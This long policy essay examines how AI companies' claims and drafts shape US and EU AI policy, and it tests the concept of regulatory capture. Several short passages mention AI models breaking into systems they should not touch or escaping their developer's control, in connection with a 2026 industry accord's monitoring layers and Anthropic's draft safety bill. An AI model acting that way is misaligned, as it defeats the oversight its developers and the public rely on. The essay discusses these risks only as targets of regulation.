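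Research played a larger part than lobbying in the history of these policies. The assumption passed from academic and industry papers on data and scaling to Buchanan, and then to regulators, who preferred something they could count and inspect. Companies did produce much of that research. The 2020 scaling laws came mostly from OpenAI, which had reason to want investors to believe that more compute would bring better models. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who all worked on them, later helped found Anthropic. Still, the central finding has held up. Its largest known error, the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data, lasted until a rival company with enough chips to train 400 models tested it.

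## How firms' assumptions reach officials

The idea that compute decides who leads reached regulators largely through published research. Firms also have more direct routes. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for an early study of these routes, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials take up). Thirteen mentioned advocacy (which includes lobbying), ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned AI companies' status among officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

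Those counts reflect what informed people worry about. They don't measure how often a route works, since an expert who mentions lobbying may have seen it happen or only read about it. The interviews are most useful as a list of routes to investigate.

### Consultation responses

US agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and on broader questions, and must consider the comments on a proposed rule before finalizing it. A firm can use a comment to put a forecast on the official record, where anyone drafting policy can find it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that commenters cite. They took 40 AI consultations run by ten federal agencies, removed very short submissions and mass mailings, and kept 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group. The researchers then used a language model to extract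 the sources each comment cited.

The researchers looked for signs of information capture, in which a firm gains control over policy by supplying more evidence than officials can check. They found that businesses supplied relatively little evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

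Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found this in industry submissions. About half of the business comments did so, but that rate did not differ reliably from other groups' rates. Organisations of the same type differed much more from one another, with the middle 95% ranging from about a sixth of the typical rate to almost six times it. Of 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues therefore conclude that the risk of information capture comes from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

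Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research (1,867 of 4,451), and the share did not differ reliably between groups. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. A preprint can be sound, and AI moves so fast that a result may be out of date by the time peer review ends. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further study.

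The method probably undercounts how much companies rely on their own work. It detects self-citation by matching authors' affiliations, which databases record better for research articles than for the websites companies mostly cite. It may therefore miss a developer's link to a technical report on its own blog. The method also can't measure the influence of claims made without a source. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 mattered to the White House mainly because Anthropic made it, and a citation count doesn't measure that.

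It is also unclear how much comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. Earlier work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. Both findings can be true if agencies answer many comments and act on a few.

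### One claim's path into the Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House requested ideas for its AI Action Plan, asking what the country needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It received more than 10,000 comments. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes an American debate that presents AI as a winner-takes-all race, in which doubters can look unpatriotic. Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive, had compared submissions to the plan in 2025. Because the request made dominance the goal, companies had strong reason to present whatever they wanted as a way to win the race.

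Anthropic's submission included a version of compute primacy in which electricity limits computing and therefore leadership. The finished plan includes the same argument.

| | Anthropic, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why power matters | "To stay at the leading edge of AI development" | "America's path to AI dominance depends on" reversing decades of stagnant energy capacity |
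| What to do | "streamlining permitting and approval processes" | "Create Streamlined Permitting for Data Centers" |
| How much, and by when | 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 | No figure and no date |

The reasoning and the remedy match, but that doesn't show the White House took either from Anthropic. On 14 January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres. Nine days later, Trump told the World Economic Forum that the United States would need to double its energy supply for AI. Both events came before the request for comments.

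Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual. "Streamlined permitting" is a stock phrase in Washington, but fifty gigawatts by 2027 was a distinctive figure that would have been hard to explain as a coincidence if it had appeared in the plan. The White House left it out, along with Anthropic's date for powerful AI and the claim in OpenAI's submission that the American industry "approaches artificial general intelligence". It wrote only that breakthroughs "have the potential to reshape the global balance of power".

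Companies may still have supplied the idea earlier. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang went to the White House in September 2024 to discuss power for data centres, four months before Biden's order. By 2025 so many people and organisations were making the claim that no single submission could have been decisive. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, as the plan's main staff drafter. Dated drafts, or his account of which submissions he used, would be better evidence than comparing the texts.

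### Testimony and lobbying

Testimony leaves a good public record. On 8 May 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the race between the United States and China would be decided by "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Microsoft sells that technology abroad and had campaigned against the Biden administration's quotas on chip exports. Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the quotas. Smith's testimony can't have caused the withdrawal, because Reuters had reported the plan the day before he spoke, but Microsoft's earlier campaign may have helped.

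Private lobbying is harder to follow. American firms have to report what they spend and which subjects they raise, but not what they claim. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. An outsider can tell from these figures that the company greatly increased its lobbying, but not whether officials believed its claims.

Europe has a better-documented case. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. *Time* obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported in June 2023 that legislators had made several of the changes OpenAI proposed. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so the changes can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. The argument prevailed only in part, because legislators then added separate duties for general-purpose models, including a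 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This case is stronger evidence than the Action Plan match because OpenAI proposed specific amendments to an existing text.

Tran and colleagues believe companies have a far larger advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media than in written comments. If so, their fairly reassuring result is about written comments, one of the routes firms need least.

### Appointments and commissions

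People who move from a firm into government can bring the firm's expectations with them, even if nobody writes those expectations down. Michael Kratsios, whose office drafted the Action Plan, came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. But he had also been the government's chief technology officer during Trump's first term, when the White House was already planning for American leadership in AI, so his career doesn't show whether he got his views from the company or from government.

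Jacob Helberg, the US-China commissioner who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state in 2025 and launched the Pax Silica initiative. He had also co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, a network that connects technology investors with legislators. According to Wikipedia, the forum and the *All-In* podcast hosted the summit at which the White House released its AI plan. The investor David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, was Trump's AI adviser at the time.

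People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first AI Safety Summit as British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Officials who hope for such jobs have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Governments have a good reason to hire from industry, which employs most of the people who know how to train a large model. Employers announce these moves, so they are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that a move changed a policy, since governments tend to recruit people who already agree with them.

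Advisory commissions are easier to examine because they publish their reasoning. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior people from Microsoft and Google. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt kept investing in AI companies while he was chair.

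In its final report in 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". The chip export controls followed three weeks later. The industry-led commission probably helped make a lead in chips a goal of national policy, but it could not decide how officials would pursue that goal. The White House went further than the commission had and imposed controls that cost American chip sellers revenue.

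### Fellowships and funded research

Few congressional offices have staff with technical training, and fellowships provide such staff at no cost to the office. Politico reported in December 2023 that the American Association for the Advancement of Science was placing AI fellows in Senate offices with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. In October 2023 it had reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in agencies and congressional offices. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that relied mostly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

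Fellows who believe that powerful AI is near can write that belief into the first draft of a bill, and later readers may never ask where it came from. Politico's reports established who funded the fellows, which an office should know when it reads a fellow's memo. The reports did not show that any fellow had changed a bill on a funder's behalf, and the fellows may have been the best-informed people involved.

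Companies also pay for some of the evidence that outsiders use to judge them. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and later conceded that it should have been more open. The funding did not make the answers less correct, and later evidence supports the same conclusion about AI's mathematical ability. But an official who treated the early scores as evidence from outside the industry was mistaken about their source.

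### Contracts and early access

Selling to government gives a firm regular contact with the people who make plans. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for a dollar for the first year, a price that makes sense as a way to get officials into the habit of using them. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Officials who use a product every day learn more about what it can and can't do than they would from a sales presentation, but they learn much less about the model that will replace it.

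Commercial language models may also influence how officials read policy. Carvão and colleagues write that many policymakers and analysts have begun to use them to interpret and even score AI legislation. The answers vary between models and prompts, and the values behind them are rarely visible. A legislator's assistant could therefore ask a company's model to assess a bill that would regulate that company. Carvão and colleagues do not show that models favour their makers. An office could check for such bias by putting the same question to several companies' models and to someone who has read the bill.

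Officials may depend most on a firm when it shows them unreleased models, because the developer chooses who sees a model and what they see it do. In January 2025 Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman would brief government officials in Washington on 30 January, and that insiders expected a breakthrough in "super-agents" with doctoral-level skills. Altman responded that the excitement had gone much too far and that OpenAI had not built AGI. On 30 January, OpenAI showed its Washington audience a research agent, which it released to paying customers three days later.

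There is no public record of what the audience concluded. A demonstration is evidence that a model can do a task, but someone who sees only successes can't estimate how often the model fails. The access framework in the June 2026 executive order should improve on this, because agencies would run their own tests on the models that developers chose to share.

### An accord that began with Meta

In autumn 2026 companies twice supplied the text itself. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea had come from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president,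 Xi Jinping, and that Huang gathered support for it among the other executives. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. All of these sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but the two outlets' accounts agree.

Six companies signed the accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but neither company signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its own models during training and use, watching for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry and for models that break into systems they should not touch. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside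 auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties and came with no penalties or deadlines, though it includes a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and summarises its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

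The design assumes that a developer's own monitoring will detect a danger early enough for its own board to act. That might hold if AI's abilities emerge gradually, but it is much less safe to assume if they arrive suddenly. The signatories did not have to agree on which is more likely. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing Trump promised never to stifle a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Amodei also expects enormous effects, and had cited them as a reason to slow down. Both men could sign the same document because it commits them to little, and to no particular view of the future.

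The text has since had some practical effect. On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. The White House said that officials and companies at the meeting also "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. The assessment may well be correct, but the companies that made the discoveries joined in delivering it, so the public statement does not independently confirm it.

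### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.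 Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in this text did not originate with Anthropic. They match California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025. If Congress adopted them, anyone tracing their source would reach Anthropic first, then the California legislature, and then the companies and advocates who argued over the state law.

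*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Hashim finds Anthropic's version weaker in two main ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audit. Blocking a model would also be very difficult, because the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

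The draft also fits badly with Anthropic's forecasts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that AI might become able to improve itself without human help next year. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and with state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. If Clark is right, such a law could be out of date within months. On that point, the draft reflects the company's interest in predictable rules more than its forecasts.

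The forecast did shape other parts of the draft. Hashim credits it with provisions that the FRONTIER Act lacks, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automating AI research. A company that expects AI to automate AI research soon is more likely than most legislators to think of writing a rule for it, which is a benefit of letting firms contribute. The strict limits on blocking models also have a defensible reason. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted, and any firm in that position would want a judge between itself and the government. He thinks Anthropic protected itself at the expense of the public. Someone who expects governments to misuse the power to block models could accept his account of the motive and still prefer the strict test.

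Responding to critics who had read the draft in Politico, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. If the draft had stayed confidential, the offices that received it would have had to find these problems themselves, and a legislator could have copied a clause into another bill without outsiders knowing who wrote it.

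## Capture, persuasion and shared belief

A company that hands a legislator a draft bill may be shaping the law for its own profit. It may also be helping someone who already agreed with it, or explaining a technology it understands better than anyone in Congress. Outsiders see the same document in each case. Critics often call all three "capture", but they need different remedies. A ban on gifts to officials won't fix a shortage of staff, and more staff won't help if none of them can judge a technical argument.

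### How officials come to agree with firms

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things a state can give an industry: money, protection from new competitors, help with related products and enforced prices. He thought any industry with enough political power would try to keep out newcomers, because a cash subsidy attracts rivals who then take a share of it. An AI licence that only large companies could afford would keep out newcomers. Stigler also noted that airlines supported airport subsidies, much as AI companies have an interest in a larger electricity supply.

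Stigler's evidence came partly from the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways mostly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short. He found this pattern, and states with more farm trucks and better roads also allowed heavier vehicles. The three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is what one would expect if railways had influenced the rules, but it doesn't show what any railway did. Scholars now treat the article as the classic statement of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it that Stigler never used the phrase there.

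In *information capture*, a company gains influence over regulators through the information it submits. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains that US agencies must consider everything people submit on a proposed rule, but nobody has to keep a submission short. A rich company can submit so much technical detail that poorer groups drop out and tired officials give in. Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the company isn't trying to manipulate them.

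Companies can control what officials know by withholding evidence as well as by overwhelming them with it, and with AI the problem is more often too little information. Businesses cited fewer sources than other groups in federal AI consultations, and companies keep to themselves the evidence officials most need, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak describes *cultural capture*, in which officials may adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Kwak tells of a visitor from a bank's usual regulator who said "No, I'm one of you" when a bank executive mistook the visitor for a member of the new consumer protection agency.

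As an example of how status gives people influence, Kwak cites a culture in which people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although being good at hunting turtles doesn't make someone a good judge of politics. The founders of AI companies have this kind of status. Their forecasts of what models will do have been better than their forecasts of when ordinary work will change, so an official who defers to them about the economy may be trusting them on a subject where their judgement is weaker.

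Kwak admits that this mechanism is usually impossible to prove. He wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". He added in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to produce them.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, try to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. One study they discuss found that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more, which is too little to be the price of a vote. They argue that legislators are short of time and staff, so a lobbyist who supplies research and drafts lets an ally do more of what the ally already wanted.

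Suppose a senator who worries about AI has enough staff to write one bill a year. With a company's draft and an industry-funded fellow, the senator can write three. The senator's opinions haven't changed, but Congress now has three bills on the subject. A colleague whose concerns interest no wealthy group can still write only one. The agenda has moved towards the issues companies care about, though nobody was deceived.

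Finally, in plain *persuasion*, a firm shows officials evidence for something it knows, and they change their minds because the evidence is good. The computer-checked proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are an example. Governments hold consultations to learn from people who know more than they do.

### Testing the argument for capture

People who call an AI policy captured usually rely on an argument like this:

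1. The firm gains if the government believes the assumption.
2. The government got the assumption from the firm.
3. Nobody independent checked it.
4. The resulting policy helps the firm.
5. So the firm has captured the government.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof. They say capture occurs when an industry deliberately turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. To prove it, a critic should first offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The critic should then show that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. The first four premises could all be true without meeting this standard.

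The first premise establishes a motive. Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character who says that every death looks suspicious if one considers only motive. Firms rarely spend money promoting claims that hurt them, so the premise holds for nearly everything they say, including claims that are true.

The stronger a company's motive to make a claim regardless of its truth, the less the claim should change an official's estimate. Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and that the company would certainly make it if it were true and would make it half the time if it were false. Hearing the claim should raise the official's estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. If the company's motive is so strong that it would make the claim either way, the estimate should stay at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 30%. The company's statement is then no evidence either way, so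 an official who treats the motive as proof that the claim is false is also making a mistake.

The second premise is about where the beliefs came from. The European Commission named three company executives among its sources for von der Leyen's remark about human reasoning, but only after someone asked. The American case is less clear. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, wrote the paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in spring 2025 while working for think tanks. In it, he expected AI to soon match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and he argued against a central government regulator. Because he already held these views, companies that wanted a friendly plan may have been helping someone who agreed with them.

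Ball's paper also shows how hard it is to trace a belief further back. He thanks several dozen people for helping him develop his ideas, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of heavy technology regulation. Kwak's mechanisms could have influenced Ball through either of them or neither.

The third premise, that nobody independent checked the claim, is often the easiest to establish and the most useful to a government. But it describes the government's failure to check, and an unchecked claim can be true. Capture can also happen without this failure, since an official who has checked a claim and found it false may still give in to pressure.

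The fourth premise has the same flaw as Stigler's trucking example. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists other explanations for a match between policy and industry wishes, including ordinary representation and a real overlap between public and private interests. AI companies want faster permits for power stations, for example, but these may also benefit everyone who pays an electricity bill.

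Private statements about an industry's influence can be misleading evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway regulator, because he expected the regulator to come to see things the railways' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have repeatedly cited as proof of early capture, shows only what Olney predicted. A leaked memo in which an AI company boasted of its influence would need to be read with the same caution.

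The usual argument for capture leaves out harm to the public interest. Engstrom (2013) observes that any claim of capture needs a view of what the public interest is, and a difficult judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the purposes of laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works poorly for AI in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and better in the EU, which has the AI Act. But EU legislators themselves postponed some of the Act's duties, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency.

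Heavy spending to prepare for transformative AI may serve the public well if the technology is five years away, but would mostly benefit suppliers if it is fifty years away. A critic therefore can't show that the policy harms the public without first judging whether the forecast is sound, which the charge of capture was supposed to settle.

Few cases meet the full standard for capture. Carpenter and Moss think the best candidate is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, admitted no new major airline between its creation in 1938 and 1971. Even there, they say, evidence that the airlines caused this is elusive. Walters (2019) examined every petition for a new or changed rule at three US agencies from 2000 to 2016 and found little evidence of full capture, though the agencies tended to soften old rules, which probably helped business most. Scheffler, in *Failure to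 Capture*, argues that the research shows little about how large business influence is.

Rules can also be partly captured. Carpenter and Moss call capture *weak* when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave the public better off than with no regulation. They suspect this is common. A critic who alleges weak capture has less to prove, and weak capture is a reason to repair a rule instead of abolishing it.

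### Interests that conflict

Nvidia and Anthropic have disagreed for years about selling chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that helps Huawei. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need chips. Despite this disagreement, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

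A company's benefit from a chip policy doesn't prove capture, because a ban on sales helps Anthropic and allowing sales helps Nvidia. Their disagreement helps officials because each company has a reason to find errors in the other's claims, for example about how quickly Huawei can catch up. Officials lack this check where the companies agree. Both companies benefit when governments believe that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and neither has much reason to pay for evidence against it.

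Financial self-interest is a poor explanation for why some people expect transformative AI soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Kokotajlo later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

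The industry's critics trained in the same field as the people who run the companies and often worked beside them, so their views are not independent evidence in the way that results from two laboratories with separate data would be. Shared belief can spread through friendship and prestige among critics as easily as among regulators.

Beliefs about AI can also lead people to acquire a financial interest in it. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it took the downsides of AI too lightly. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely than others to found AI companies, so founders would hold strong views even if money had no influence on what people believe. This doesn't make their views right, but it weakens the inference that the financial interest came first.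 The same applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun doubted that language models would reach human-level AI long before he started a company built on a different approach, and he now has a commercial reason to go on doubting it.

### The dispute over pacing

In 2026 the firms began asking for restraint, which should be harder to explain as self-interest. In June Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency rules and adopt binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. That month Anthropic (2026) published a framework asking governments to require catastrophic-risk testing and outside evaluators. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

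Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His November sequel proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

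Amodei's ideas met a "chilly reception" outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had called the November plan regulatory capture. In September, Sacks had asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, an argument discussed in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

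The reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each company may want a joint slowdown but refuse to go first. Rivals who privately agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. A company could therefore be sincere in asking for a law. Sacks's question is still a fair one about steps a company can take alone without giving up much, such as giving outside evaluators more access.

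In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes from the opposite political direction. He agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would hold even if all of Amodei's forecasts were right. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

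The November plan's mandatory testing has fixed costs that small developers can bear less easily, so it could work as the entry barrier that Stigler described. But the plan's wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leader most. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is 2.3 to 3.5 points of progress, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead of the previous record when it came out. Unless rivals had to wait too, Anthropic would lose about half of such a lead or more. The Altman and Brockman proposal looks most like a cartel if the companies set and enforce the limits themselves, and much less so if an outside body does.

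Critics have also accused Anthropic's draft bill of opposite faults. Sacks said that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim thought the bill too weak to restrain Anthropic. Carpenter and Moss would call the first fault a barrier to entry and the second *corrosive capture*, in which firms make regulation less strict than the public interest requires. A bill could have both faults, burdening small companies while doing little to restrain large ones.

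Sacks has invested in many technology companies, which is a reason to check his claim that a fixed compute threshold would cover more and more companies. The claim is correct, unless the bill exempts small companies in some other way. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the cost will fall to about $4 million in three years, which many start-ups could afford. Ball made the same objection to such thresholds in 2025 and suggested regulating companies instead of individual models.

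None of these proposals yet counts as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because Congress had not adopted any of them by early December 2026. Sacks may be describing an attempt at capture.

### Distant dangers and real warnings

Critics have long suspected that talk of future catastrophe distracts regulators from what AI does now. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argue that claims about an arms race and "existential" risk have let AI companies decide how much danger the public must accept. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to judge which are acceptable. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year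 per 10,000 people, close to the risks of ordinary life.

Their complaint applies to some current AI rules. Anthropic's draft bill specifies how large a disaster must be, but its only requirement about likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and imminent". By contrast, Starr's limit is a rate, so a regulator can test a reactor design against it.

The argument is less convincing where it treats racing and existential risk as a single excuse for faster deployment, because many people who fear catastrophe want AI to slow down. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found some evidence that the public isn't distracted: in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk didn't make participants less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But legislators have limited time, and a committee that spends its year on superintelligence may never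 get to hiring software.

The opposite suspicion is that calling warnings "hype" has become an excuse to ignore them. In finance, for example, Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and in 2005 gave it a long list of reasons. According to the commission's inspector general, staff discounted him partly because he was a competitor who might be after a reward. Those objections concerned his motives rather than his evidence about Madoff's returns, and he was right about the fraud.

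Accusing others of capture can also serve an interest. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, because large technology companies are likely to shape new technology laws. Courts may handle many AI disputes well, but they usually act after someone has been hurt, so they offer little protection against the disasters that the pacing proposals address. Carpenter and Moss also warn that people who allege capture often move straight to abolishing the rules, which some companies would welcome.

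### Signs that separate the cases

Outsiders can rarely see into an official's mind, but records can make some explanations much more likely than others.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials set aside contrary advice after the firm pressed them, and the policy defeats the purpose of a law | The policy costs the firm more than it gains |
| Information capture | The firm supplied most of the technical evidence, and officials could not get the underlying data | Officials reproduced the results themselves |
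| Cultural capture | Officials share the industry's view but can't cite evidence for it, and met few outsiders | They held the view before they dealt with the industry |
| Help for an ally | The official already favoured the policy, and the firm then provided drafts or staff | The official changed sides after meeting the firm |
| Persuasion | Officials can explain the evidence to a sceptic, and revise the policy when it changes | They keep the policy after the claim fails |

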